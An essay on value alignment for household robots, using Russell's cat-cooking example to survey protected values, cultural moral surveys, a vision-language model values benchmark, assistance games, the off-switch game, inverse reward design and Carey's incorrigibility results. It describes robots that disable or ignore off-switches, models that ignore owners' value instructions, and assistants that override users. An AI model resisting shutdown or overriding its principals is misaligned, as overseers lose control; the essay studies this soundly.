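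A maximising robot needs a complete ranking of its options, and if it treats unranked options as interchangeable, it can make its owners worse off. Suppose it gives the cat to a neighbour, along with the filter, because that is neither better nor worse than keeping her. A week later, it brings her back without the filter, because that is neither better nor worse than leaving her next door. Each step looked permissible, but the family has its cat back and has lost the filter. The robot can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up. It still has no basis for the first choice, which the parents should make.

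### Values that people refuse to trade

Psychologists have studied such refusals under the name "protected values". *Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) defines these as values that resist trade-offs with other values, especially economic ones. It proposes that protected values come from rules about action, and that people care about taking part in a transaction as well as about its results.

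*How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) reports that in earlier experiments, people with a protected value for forests said they shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase wouldn't affect any forest. They tended to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. They were also less willing than other people to destroy one forest to save several.

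A robot that copied this pattern exactly would refuse to cook the cat, but it might see little difference between losing one animal and losing five. If one of five cats had a fatal infection, the robot might refuse to have that cat put down to save the others. A constraint on the robot's own actions helps keep it from cooking the cat, but the robot also needs some concern for what happens to the animals.

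To find out how firmly people hold these values, Baron and Leshner interviewed 50 students about 13 actions, such as cutting down an old forest or testing cosmetics on baby rabbits. The students could call an action unacceptable however great the benefits, or acceptable if the benefits were great enough. They gave the first answer 57 percent of the time overall and 44 percent for the rabbit testing.

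The interviewer then asked the students to think of benefits that would justify the actions they had ruled out. They succeeded in 53 percent of those cases, and in 41 percent for the rabbits. But imagining an exception rarely changed their minds, and they withdrew only about 10 percent of their absolute answers.

A second experiment gave 50 people online a list of possible exceptions. They would accept the action to save a human life in 30 percent of cases, but for economic benefits in only 11 percent. In 38 percent of cases, they could not imagine any situation that would make it acceptable. These answers fit a constraint with exceptions for emergencies better than a tradeoff in which any large enough benefit, of whatever kind, would justify the action. Nobody asked about cooking a pet, though, and the participants had nothing at stake. They might answer differently if they had no food at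 home.

Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues note that someone who refuses every exchange acts as if the protected thing had infinite utility, and they question whether that idea is coherent. The robot that put an infinite penalty on the cat's death could no longer choose between plans that carried any risk of it. People cope better, and in later experiments by Baron and Leshner they were less absolute when the harm was small or unlikely. This may be why a family that would never sell its cat still lets her out near a road. The Association for Psychological Science's *Morals do not Conquer all in Decision Making* reports that people with protected values pay more attention to consequences when a question directs them to net benefits.

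A manufacturer would have trouble measuring how much a family values its cat by asking its members. Fiske and Tetlock write in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people find it morally offensive to be asked to put a monetary value on their children or on acts of friendship. A robot would likewise upset a seven-year-old, and learn very little, by asking how many desserts the cat was worth.

The answers may also be unreliable. *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* reports that the range of amounts in the questions affected answers differently when protected values were involved, and concludes that such surveys may not measure preferences well in those cases. People with protected values also expected to feel guiltier about trade-offs. A family might therefore be more upset by a robot that asked about a trade-off and got the right answer than by one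 that never asked.

The family's spending is also a poor guide to what it values. *The price of not putting a price on love* (2016) found that people avoid weighing costs and benefits when a purchase involves both money and a loved one. They don't look for a cheaper option or ask for a discount, so they spend more than they otherwise would. If families treat pets in the same way, a robot that saw them pay a vet $3,000 without comparing prices should not conclude that the cat is worth exactly $3,000 to them, because they may not have weighed the cat against the money at all.

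### When the parents disagree

If one parent would give up the cat for 10 points of benefit and the other for 990, the robot could average the two and value the cat at 500. But if the second parent says that no benefit would ever be enough, the average is infinite and the first parent's view no longer affects it. Baron and Leshner describe this problem in surveys about public spending, where one absolute answer can outweigh everyone else's. If two people hold absolute values that conflict, such as one parent refusing ever to part with the cat and the other refusing to let the child wheeze for another night, no decision is possible.

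Baron and Leshner also note that people in negotiations often claim an absolute value as a ploy. A parent who knew that the robot averaged answers would have a reason to exaggerate. The manufacturer could cap the weight of each person's answer, but then both parents might claim the maximum.

A simpler rule is to give each parent a veto over anything irreversible. The cat then survives, and the parents can continue to discuss what to do about her. A veto would work less well for reversible decisions, such as whether the cat sleeps in the allergic child's room, because it would always favour the parent who wanted no change.

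Russell thinks weighing many people's preferences is probably the hardest part of his programme, and he wants help with it from economists, sociologists and moral philosophers. His TED talk gives two examples of getting it wrong. In the first, a man has forgotten his twentieth wedding anniversary and has a meeting with the secretary-general that evening. His digital assistant arranges for the secretary-general's plane to be delayed, which helps one couple but holds up everyone on board. In the second, a man comes home very hungry and asks his robot for dinner. The robot replies that people in South Sudan need help more urgently and leaves him to cook for himself.

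A robot that counted everyone's needs equally would spend most of its time helping people outside its owner's household, while one that counted only its owner's needs would be a danger to the neighbours. Families roughly solve this problem by giving their own members priority within limits. For instance, they cook for their own children first but don't steal food from next door. Russell does not say where a robot's limits should be, but he writes in Scientific American that some people are "just plain evil" and that machines should neither help nor copy them, so he doesn't want the robot to give every preference its full weight.

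### The family that ate its dog

Households also differ from one another. Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, told people about a family whose dog died when a car hit it outside their house. The family had heard that dog meat was delicious, so they cooked the dog and ate it for dinner. The story was one of several about harmless acts that many people find offensive.

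Interviewers spoke to 360 people in Recife and Porto Alegre in Brazil and in Philadelphia in the United States. In each city, they interviewed 30 adults (aged 19 to 26) and 30 children (aged 10 to 12) of higher social status, and the same numbers of lower status. Among other questions, they asked whether anyone should stop or punish the family. They also described a country where people often did what the family did and one where people never did, and asked whether both customs were acceptable or one was bad. People who called one custom bad were treating the act as wrong everywhere, not just against local custom.

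| City and social status | Adults: stop or punish | Adults: wrong everywhere | Children: stop or punish | Children: wrong everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, lower | 57% | 60% | 100% | 97% |
| Recife, higher | 40% | 13% | 87% | 80% |
| Porto Alegre, lower | 50% | 60% | 57% | 80% |
| Porto Alegre, higher | 33% | 17% | 47% | 53% |
| Philadelphia, lower | 80% | 57% | 67% | 80% |
| Philadelphia, higher | 10% | 7% | 43% | 27% |

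The widest gap between adults was within one American city. Interviewers found the higher-status adults on a walkway at the University of Pennsylvania and the lower-status adults outside a McDonald's in the poor area around the campus. Ten percent of the first group wanted someone to stop or punish the family, compared with 80 percent of the second. Haidt says on his website that the differences between social classes within each country were much greater than those between Brazil and the United States.

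A robot with one setting for Brazil and another for the United States would therefore be wrong for many households. A setting for social class would be crude too, and insulting. The groups had only 30 people each, and class coincided with race in Philadelphia and with schooling in all three cities, so a manufacturer can't learn from the study which difference matters. The study also can't be used to predict what a particular family thinks.

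The children condemned the act more often than the adults did in almost every comparison, so a robot that learned only from the parents could still horrify the children it was cooking for.

The results also suggest that a robot that predicted disapproval only from harm would be least accurate in the households most likely to disapprove. About 72 percent of adults said it would bother them to see the events in the dog story, but only 10 percent mentioned a victim outside the family. Across all the offensive stories, Haidt and colleagues checked whether perceived harm or being bothered better predicted people's judgment that an act was wrong everywhere. In the more permissive groups, perceived harm matched the judgment in 66 percent of cases and being bothered in 55 percent. In the groups that condemned the acts most, the figures were 56 and 70 percent.

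The students who left the dog-eating family alone were judging owners who chose to eat a dog that was already dead, so their answer does not extend to Russell's robot, which kills a living cat without the family's agreement. The closer case is an owner who asks the robot to cook a pet that a car has just killed. A sensible default for a robot sold worldwide would be never to suggest this, but to let the owners request it where the law allows. Few families would want it, and it is easier for those few to ask than for everyone else to forbid it.

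### Does the cat count only because people love her?

Under Russell's first principle, the machine serves only human preferences, so the cat matters only as far as people care about her. In the story, the family loves her, which is enough to save her.

If a family with an allergic child give their cat to a kind neighbour, they lose her company, much as they would if she died. For the cat, being rehomed is very different from being cooked. A robot that counted only her sentimental value to the family, and not her own welfare, would greatly underestimate that difference.

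Russell's principle says that the robot must respect everybody's preferences, not only its owners'. Many people who have never met the cat would hate the idea of a robot cooking her, and their preferences protect her too. They also protect strays to some extent. But this protection depends on how many people mind and how much, so an animal that few people care about, such as the hen that the family keeps for eating, gets very little. Her death doesn't lower the family's score, and under the principle her suffering counts only if it troubles some person.

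Many writers on animal ethics reject this. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that equal interests deserve equal consideration whatever the species, so the hen's suffering would count in its own right. Tom Regan held that such animals have a value of their own and that people may not treat them as mere resources. If Regan is right, the constraint protects the hen as well as the cat, and the robot should serve the crackers or order a meatless meal.

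Defenders of the principle can answer that someone has to choose the weights. A robot that gave animals more weight than its owners do might refuse to roast a chicken or set a mousetrap, and few families would agree to that. Its designers would have replaced the family's judgment with their own. This is a strong argument against a robot that imposes disputed moral views on the household, but it doesn't show that the family's judgment is right.

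The difficulty for designers is deciding whether to count the cat's preferences alongside the family's, not the technical problem of learning them. In Scientific American, Russell describes inverse reinforcement learning, a method for working out what someone values from how they behave, and says that it can apply to "a human, canine or cockroach". A robot could use it to learn that the cat likes the sofa and avoids the hot oven.

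Even if only human preferences count, the robot needs to know why people have them. Suppose the children grow up and leave, and the parents no longer feel much for the old cat. If the robot had attributed their objection to cooking her to affection, it would expect the objection to fade too. But many owners would still object as strongly as before, because they think cooking her would be wrong. The robot could predict their wishes correctly for fifteen years and then cook the cat because it wrongly expected them not to mind.

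### What people want from a robot when norms conflict

Li, Milani and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures*, asked people directly about household robots. Their online survey presented 15 situations in which norms such as safety, privacy, honesty and obedience pull in different directions. The 301 respondents in the United States and 435 in China rated each of the robot's options from 1, strongly disagree, to 7, strongly agree. These are some of the average ratings:

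| Situation | What the robot does | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dinner guest may be allergic to the food | Interrupts and tells everyone | 4.49 | 3.56 |
| A dinner guest may be allergic to the food | Does nothing | 1.66 | 4.21 |
| There is a fire or burst pipe while the owner is in the bathroom | Goes straight in | 5.35 | 4.56 |
| There is a fire or burst pipe while the owner is in the bathroom | Knocks first | 4.32 | 4.79 |
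| Someone asks about an outfit | Gives an honest judgment | 5.40 | 4.69 |
| Someone asks about an outfit | Answers tactfully | 3.94 | 5.14 |
| A grocery order lacks payment details | Asks the owner | 5.97 | 5.35 |
| A grocery order lacks payment details | Looks them up in past orders | 3.72 | 4.47 |

The groups in both countries agreed on some points. They liked it best when the robot quietly told its owner about the guest's allergy, and they preferred it to ask for payment details. They were also more willing to let it barge into the bathroom for a fire than for a burst pipe. A fixed ranking that always put safety above privacy, or the reverse, would not match these answers, because people's willingness to give up privacy depended on how serious the danger was.

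The largest difference was over doing nothing about the allergy, but it may not reflect different values. Li and colleagues suggest that food allergies are less common in Asia and that people there take them less seriously. If so, the respondents may care equally about guests but disagree about the danger. A robot with accurate medical knowledge could resolve that disagreement without taking sides on values.

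Most of the other differences were small compared with the variation within each country. The average ratings for going straight into the bathroom were 0.79 points apart, while the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread around the average, was about 1.9 in both countries. Nationality explained only about 4 percent of the variation, so, as with the eaten dog, a robot could infer little about a household from its country. The American respondents were also nearly ten years older on average, which could account for part of the gap.

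### Ten models in 8,707 homes

Many household robots now use a vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text, to choose their next step. Han, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Robot Values*, tested how such models choose when human values conflict. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. The robot can mop the floor so that nobody slips, or it can try to comfort her.

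AI generated the scenes and pictures. Each scene began with a real World Values Survey respondent's details, such as age, country, health and occupation, along with a room and a time of day. Language models used these to write a situation and propose 17 actions for the robot, each favouring a different value. The models then predicted how the people involved would react to each action and used those reactions to identify the value it served. Automatic checks and one researcher's inspection of the images reduced 16,000 scenarios to 8,707, with 59,612 actions between them. The survey respondents came from 64 countries.

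Ten models used in robotics first chose whichever action seemed most appropriate. Han and colleagues sorted the actions by the ten norms from Li and colleagues' survey and scored each norm by how often it beat the others. The scoring method assumes that:

chance of choosing norm A over norm B = weight of A ÷ (weight of A + weight of B)

If safety had three times the weight of privacy, for example, a model would choose safety over privacy 75 percent of the time. Most of the models gave high weight to safety and to accommodating people's routines, and low weight to privacy and security, which here means safeguarding sensitive information. A robot with these preferences might check on a teenager through a closed bedroom door more readily than the teenager would like.

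A family could accept those defaults if it could change them, so Han and colleagues next told the models which norm to put first. The models chose correctly 65 to 80 percent of the time when the instruction matched the action they already preferred, but only 13.4 to 24.6 percent of the time when it conflicted with their preference. In the conflicting cases, six of the ten models did worse than random choice, which would have been correct about 20 percent of the time.

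The scores below chance suggest that the models often ignored the instruction and repeated their usual choice, rather than misunderstood it. That choice is always wrong in the conflicting cases, so a model that always repeated it would score close to zero. Failure to understand the actions explains only part of the low scores. Even when a model could correctly name the norm behind an action, its accuracy in the conflicting cases was between 15.9 and 29.3 percent. More specific instructions, which named a value in the words of the scene, raised only the top of that range, to 31.2 percent.

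Han and colleagues trained one of the smallest models, Qwen3-VL-2B, on 70 percent of the scenes, and its accuracy in the conflicting cases rose from 18 to 78 percent on scenes it had not seen. Its accuracy rose only from 48 to 53.5 percent on a separate test, in which it had to choose the written reply that fitted a given value. The large gain came on scenes from the same generator as the training scenes, so the model may have learned how that generator expresses a norm as well as how to follow instructions, and a family's own instructions would be less tidy than the generator's.

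The results also provide little evidence about the most capable AI systems. Eight of the ten models are small by current standards, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns. Han and colleagues left out general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and judged it impractical to run Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, Google's model for robots, on all the scenes because of its cost and usage limits.

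The format also has limits. The models choose from a prewritten list of reasonable actions, whereas a robot in a kitchen has to generate its own, which might be unreasonable. Each action counts as serving only one norm, although mopping the hallway could be both safe and considerate. Language models generated the reactions, and no one from the 64 countries judged the actions, so the test can show whether a robot follows an instruction about values, but not whether its choices would please a family in Libya or Brazil.

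Russell's cat-cooking robot could not have appeared in these scenes. Han and colleagues wanted situations in which reasonable people could disagree, so they told the generator to avoid any with one obvious right answer, and they filtered out reckless actions. Their instructions also allowed only people and the robot to have a stake in the decision. A scene could include a cat, but a model could earn no credit for considering what would happen to her.

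## A robot that is unsure and asks

To keep a robot from cooking the cat, Russell proposes one that serves the family's preferences but starts out unsure what they are. In 2016 and 2017, he and several colleagues at Berkeley formulated this idea mathematically. Their results show when a robot does or doesn't have a reason to call the parent before cooking the cat.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined what researchers now usually call an assistance game. They began with two flaws in the simpler plan of having a robot watch people, work out their values and adopt them. A robot that watched someone make coffee every morning might come to want coffee for itself, when it should want the person to have some. The plan also assumes that people act as if the robot weren't there, but someone making coffee efficiently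 teaches the robot less than someone who shows it where the spare coffee is and answers when it asks what the button with the steam symbol does.

The game has two players, a human and a robot, and these parts:

- The possible states of the world (an empty fridge and a cat on the sofa, for example), the actions open to each player, and the probability that those actions lead from one state to another.
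- A description of the person's preferences, written θ (theta). The person knows θ and the robot does not.
- A reward that depends on the state, both players' actions and θ. Both players receive the same reward.
- A prior, meaning the probabilities that both players give to each starting state and each θ before the game begins, and a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count.

Because the robot and the person share the same reward, the robot gains nothing from a dinner the person would hate. Both gain when the robot learns θ, so asking and teaching can increase their reward even though nobody has programmed either as a goal.

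In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot learns only that she prefers paperclips, guesses that the preference is strong, and makes 90, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but a robot that understands this as a sign that she values the two about equally then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

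Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can play optimally by tracking only the current state and its beliefs about θ. This makes the game far easier to solve than most games with hidden information, though it is still hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster method that also does not assume the person is perfectly rational. The method made it possible to solve larger games, in which the human player taught and the robot interpreted her actions as lessons.

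### Why the robot leaves its off-switch alone

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a very small assistance game to study whether a robot would let someone stop it. The robot has a plan that is worth U to the person, but it doesn't know U. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the person can allow the plan or switch the robot off. A rational person who knows U allows the plan when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Writing E for the average over the robot's beliefs, its three choices are worth:

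- acting at once: E[U]
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting: E[max(U, 0)]

max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least max(E[U], 0), the better of the other two choices. The robot never loses by waiting, and it gains whenever U could turn out either positive or negative.

Suppose a robot plans to cook the cat. Doing so is worth 8 if the family doesn't mind and −992 if it does, and the robot thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the family minds. Acting at once is then worth −2 on average, while letting the parent decide is worth 7.92. A robot that is 99.9 percent sure the family doesn't mind still does better to let the parent decide, because acting is worth 7 and waiting 7.992.

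This works because the parent's decision tells the robot something about U. If the robot believed the parent was as likely to stop a good plan as a bad one, as lightning would be, it would have no reason to wait. A robot that is certain of U also gains nothing by waiting. If it is sure that cooking the cat is worth 8, waiting for a perfectly rational parent is also worth 8. If the parent might wrongly stop it one time in 100, waiting is worth 7.92, so the robot goes ahead.

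### A stated goal as evidence

The same reasoning applies to the objective that a designer gives the robot. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the fact that designers write an objective with particular settings in mind and make sure that it works there. The robot should therefore read the objective as evidence of what the designer wants in those settings. They compare this to the way a listener interprets a remark in context, following Grice. Their main assumption is:

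probability of the stated objective, given the true one, is proportional to exp(k × average true score of the behaviour that the stated objective produces in the designer's settings)

Here k represents how good the robot assumes the designer is at writing objectives. The robot uses the stated objective to infer which true objectives are probable. If two candidates would have led to the same behaviour in the designer's settings, the stated objective gives the robot no reason to prefer either.

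Suppose that the designer of the dinner robot pictured only kitchens with a full fridge and no animals, and wrote the objective "nutrition minus cost", which gives the cat's life a weight of zero. Adding a penalty of 1,000 for the loss of a pet would not have changed the dinners the robot served in those kitchens. The designer therefore never had to choose a weight for the cat's life, and the robot should keep the estimate of the cat's value that it had before it read the objective.

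The missing penalty would be strong evidence if the designer had tested the robot beside an empty fridge with a cat in the room. Suppose that a designer who cared about cats would leave out the penalty after such a test one time in 1,000, and one who didn't care would leave it out half the time. If the robot had initially thought both kinds of designer equally likely, it should now be about 99.8 percent sure that its designer doesn't care about cats.

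Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld called Lavaland. The designer expects the robot to cross dirt and grass on its way to a target, and writes an objective for those three kinds of ground. The robot then has to cross maps on which 5 percent of the squares are lava. A robot that took the objective literally often walked through the lava. One that used inverse reward design avoided it much more reliably, even when it had no category for lava and worked from 50 raw measurements of each square. Both robots did worse when a program first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the program could label lava as the target, and the other did worse because the designer's wishes were harder to infer from sorted squares. A kitchen robot whose vision system recognised only ingredients might likewise label the cat as an ingredient.

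The Lavaland robot stayed out of the lava by choosing the route with the best worst-case score across a sample of plausible objectives. Being unsure was not enough by itself, because a robot that simply averages over the objectives it thinks possible behaves as if the average were the true one. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the general aim as avoiding actions whose reward varies widely between plausible objectives.

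In the kitchen, the worst case for the cat dinner is −992, so this robot cooks the hen. An impact penalty makes a robot wary of all change, while inverse reward design makes it wary mainly of things its designer never considered. A robot using inverse reward design can therefore cook a hen if hens were part of the tests, but it would turn down a neighbour's unfamiliar but delicious casserole. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, noting that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. They expect it would be better for the robot to use its doubts to ask the designer follow-up questions.

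### Cook the cat, ask, or cook the hen

How sure must the robot be before asking stops being worthwhile? Let p be the probability it assigns to the family cherishing the cat. The hen is known to be acceptable and scores 6 points. Asking subtracts 1 point for the interruption and delay, and we assume for now that the parent always answers correctly.

- Cooking the cat without asking scores 8, minus 1,000 if the family cherishes her, so it is worth 8 − 1,000p.
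- If the robot asks and the parent agrees, it cooks the cat for 8 − 1 = 7. If the parent refuses, it cooks the hen for 6 − 1 = 5. Asking is therefore worth 7(1 − p) + 5p, or 7 − 2p.
- Cooking the hen without asking is worth 6.

| p | Cook the cat | Ask | Cook the hen | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 7 | 6 | Cook the cat |
| 0.0005 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6 | Cook the cat |
| 0.01 | −2 | 6.98 | 6 | Ask |
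| 0.3 | −292 | 6.4 | 6 | Ask |
| 0.9 | −892 | 5.2 | 6 | Cook the hen |

The robot cooks the cat without asking only if p is below 1 in 998, or about 0.001. If p is between that and 0.5, it asks, and if p is above 0.5, it cooks the hen. The robot whose designer had tested it with a cat and an empty fridge was 99.8 percent sure that cats are food, so its p was 0.002 and it would still call to ask.

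In the lecture that Northeastern University reported, Russell's ideal robot sees the cat and calls the mother. By this calculation, a robot that understood families well would put p close to 1 and cook the hen without calling. A robot that calls thinks the cat is probably food, so a parent might be glad that it asked but still alarmed by the question.

The robot has more reason to ask when the kitchen is empty. If the hen is gone and the next best dinner is a delivery worth 4, asking is worthwhile up to p = 0.75. The limit rises to about 0.83 if there are only crackers, and to 0.875 if there is nothing at all. Above the limit, the robot leaves the cat alone without asking.

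The robot also needs the 1,000 in its calculation, so someone must have taught it that losing a pet could be terrible, though nobody has to tell it that this family feels that way about this cat.

### If the robot starts with the wrong beliefs

A robot that is certain p is zero never asks. It also never learns, because under the rules of probability no evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero.

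*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming mistake can have the same effect. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) In Carey's game, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and the person knows which. In 10 percent of cases, the robot's reward function has a plus sign where it should have a minus, so the robot believes that the −50 outcome is worth +54. It then takes the risky action whatever the person orders. The error therefore leads to the −50 outcome in 5 percent of games, which lowers the average by 2.5 points. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the person's average result is negative whatever she does.

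An off-switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it. Suppose the kitchen robot has the same fault and adds 1,000 points for cooking a cherished pet. If the parent shouts "No, we love her!", the robot gains evidence that the cat is cherished, so it expects a higher score for cooking her.

The theorem about waiting is still correct, but it assumes that the robot reasons from the right beliefs. Carey objects that people most need an off-switch when something else in the robot has already gone wrong. In the same game, programming the robot to stop on command, whatever it has calculated, raises the average result from below zero to 0.9. Even then, a faulty robot may find a way to avoid situations where anyone can give the command. Rewarding the robot for shutting down may lead it to shut down for the reward even when it is working properly. Carey recommends a small,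 simple shutdown module that engineers can check thoroughly, in a robot with no incentive to remove or bypass it.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) describes simulated robots that inferred a person's preferences from a series of orders and could disobey an order that seemed to be a mistake. Robots whose models left out some of what the person cared about disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than if they had followed every order. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than they needed to be, but still did better than robots that always obeyed. A manufacturer unsure whether families care about goldfish should therefore include goldfish in the robot's model.

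The robot could also start with a trial period of ten orders. It obeys each one and checks whether it would have chosen to follow that order if it had been the first it ever received. A certain kind of robot with a good model should nearly always pass this check. If the robot often fails, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying after the trial. In the simulations, the trial helped robots whose models lacked features and did not harm the others.

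The trial would catch a kitchen robot that kept failing to predict what the parent ordered. But Carey describes a robot that cannot tell two different actions apart. It predicts the person's orders perfectly throughout the trial, and afterwards always performs the worse action. A trial of ten ordinary evenings with a full fridge would also fail to reveal a mistake about the cat.

Manufacturers can't avoid the difficulty just by having the robot consider every possibility. *Book Review*, an essay on *Human Compatible* from the blog Slate Star Codex, retells Russell's example of a robot that learns that someone values paperclips at 80 cents, when she actually values them at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. The robot can't discover this if it never considered that her values might depend on the day, but if it considered every possibility, it would learn only what she wants at one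 minute on one day in one room. Similarly, a family might be willing to eat a hen but not one with a name.

### If the parent gives the wrong answer

People also make mistakes when they answer. Suppose the parent is in a meeting and gives the wrong answer one time in 100, and the robot does as she says. Asking is now worth about 6.98 − 11.96p, because a mistaken "yes" can lead the robot to cook the family's cat. The robot should ask only while p is below about 0.08, and cook the hen above that. The lower limit for asking hardly changes. If the parent is unreliable, that is mostly a reason to leave the cat alone, because the robot has a good alternative in this kitchen.

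*The Off-Switch Game* also studies people who make mistakes:

chance that the person allows the plan = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−U ÷ noise))

More noise makes the person's decisions more random. If the noise is 4, the person allows a plan worth 8 about 88 percent of the time and almost never allows one worth −992. Under this model, then, people err mainly when little is at stake. But a parent on a bad phone line who hears "the cod" instead of "the cat" will approve the worst plan as readily as a good one. A robot can guard against this by sending a photograph, or by repeating the question in other words before it does anything irreversible.

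If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that:

gain from waiting = variance of the belief × how strongly the person's decision responds to U − |average of the belief| × chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess

A robot should wait if it is unsure and its owner is sensible, but not if it is nearly sure and its owner is erratic. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off-switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a compatible result for a robot that has to infer people's preferences from their messages. If the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain.

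A perfectly rational parent may still lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when the person and the robot each see only part of the situation, the robot can have an incentive to disable its off switch even if the person makes no errors. For example, a parent at the office may tell the robot to order a delivery, not knowing that the shop has closed. A robot that expected such an answer might decide not to ask. *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which a robot in an assistance game will shut down when it should. Two of them are that the robot knows everything the person has observed and that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown, and few families would meet both.

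The off-switch game also lets the robot learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, look for the answer itself and then decide. A kitchen robot could look through the family's photographs instead of calling the parent. That would be harmless, and less trouble for the parent, if the robot interpreted the photographs correctly and kept its switch working.

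### If the robot has learned enough

A robot that defers because it is unsure should defer less as it learns. Milli and colleagues prove this for a robot that correctly models a person who sometimes gives poor orders. In the long run, the robot follows an order only when that order is the best one. They see this as a benefit, because a robot that always obeys can never do better than its owner's judgment, while Carey sees it as a loss of control. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites their papers as opposing sides of a debate over whether this behaviour is desirable.

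Russell answers in Scientific American that a machine may keep learning about human values but "may never achieve complete certainty". The dinner robot, however, stops asking well before it is certain, so its remaining uncertainty may not protect the cat. Suppose it starts at p = 0.5 and notices that the cat has no collar, sleeps in the shed and eats scraps. If it considers each fact ten times as likely in a family that doesn't care about her, p falls to 1 in 1,001, just below the limit of 1 in 998, and the robot cooks the cat without asking.

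The robot is wrong to treat the three facts as independent, since all three could be true of a much-loved farm cat. A robot that counts related clues separately will become too confident, and its owners won't notice the problem until it stops asking.

Designers could make a robot permanently less sure than the evidence justifies, but that would make it less useful. In simulations for *The Off-Switch Game*, robots were most valuable when their uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made them more willing to wait but reduced their value. The loss was greater when they had more actions to choose from, and a household robot has many.

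### If the robot never stops asking

A robot that asks too many trivial questions can become less likely to ask an important one. If it calls about the cat, it may also call about the onions, the good saucepan and the last of the milk. By the tenth call, the parent is annoyed and pays less attention. If this raises the penalty for a question from 1 point to 2, the dinner robot should never ask, because it can gain at most 2 points by cooking the cat instead of the hen. It then cooks the cat whenever p is below 0.002, twice the old limit.

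The robot could ask a more general question once, on the day it arrives, about which animals in the house are food. The answer may serve for 100 dinners. The loss from asking would then be 0.01 per dinner, and asking would be worthwhile for any p between about 0.00001 and 0.995. The family would still have to tell the robot when the answer changes, for example when a child names a hen and it becomes a pet.

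Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, made an influential early attempt to ration questions. Their system, KnowNo, used a language model to plan a robot's next step:

1. The model proposes four possible steps, and the system adds "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a score for how likely it is to be right.
3. The system compares the scores with a threshold. The researchers set it beforehand from about 400 examples with known answers, so that the right option passes as often as the user requires, such as 85 percent of the time.
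4. If only one option passes, the robot carries it out. If several do, it asks a person to choose.

In an office kitchen, a robot was told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there was a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. Using KnowNo, the robot asked for help in 67 percent of the kitchen trials and completed the task in 76 percent. With a simpler method for choosing when to ask, it did about as well but needed help in 81 percent of trials. With no help, it completed 51 percent. When the robot used KnowNo to sort toy food by a person's tastes over several steps, it asked at least once in 92 percent of trials.

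These rates would exhaust most families, though they come from 2023 language models on deliberately ambiguous tasks. The guarantee of success also assumes that people answer correctly and that new tasks resemble the 400 examples. More importantly, it counts all failures equally. A robot that handled every ordinary dinner well could meet an 85 percent target and still cook the cat on the one night when the fridge was empty. The dinner calculation avoids this by counting the loss of a cherished cat as 1,000 points.

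Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024), in *REX*, studied how people feel about a robot that changes the plan without asking. Online, 162 people each read one of six stories about a household robot that could not do exactly what its owner had asked. Each person saw four versions of the story. In one the robot did nothing, and in the other three it tried something else, with increasingly full explanations. Only 24.6 percent of responses called doing nothing appropriate. Approval of the alternative rose from 47.5 percent with a brief explanation to 76.5 percent with a full one.

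Reactions varied widely across the stories that make up the averages. In one, the owner asks the robot to fill the dining-room vase with flowers from the backyard. The robot can't go outside, so it takes the flowers from the vase in the living room, and 51.9 percent of participants found this inappropriate. This is a small, reversible case of harm as a means, since the robot fills one vase by emptying another. In another story, the robot can't walk the dogs, so it opens the back door for them instead. Sixty-five percent objected, and some worried that the dogs would run off. Only 11 percent objected when the robot put groceries on the kitchen table because another member of the household had told it not to use the counter.

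The robot could not ask first in any of the versions, so the ratings don't show how people would compare asking with trying a solution. Lee and colleagues also interviewed 24 other people, who met a physical robot in stories involving safety, privacy or extra work. Five of the eight who had the safety stories said the robot should not try its own solution. One of them said, "I just want the robot to stop before something bad happens." Six of the eight who had stories about extra work would let it try if the likely consequences were minor. These answers roughly match the dinner calculation, though the groups were small and people were reacting to staged situations.

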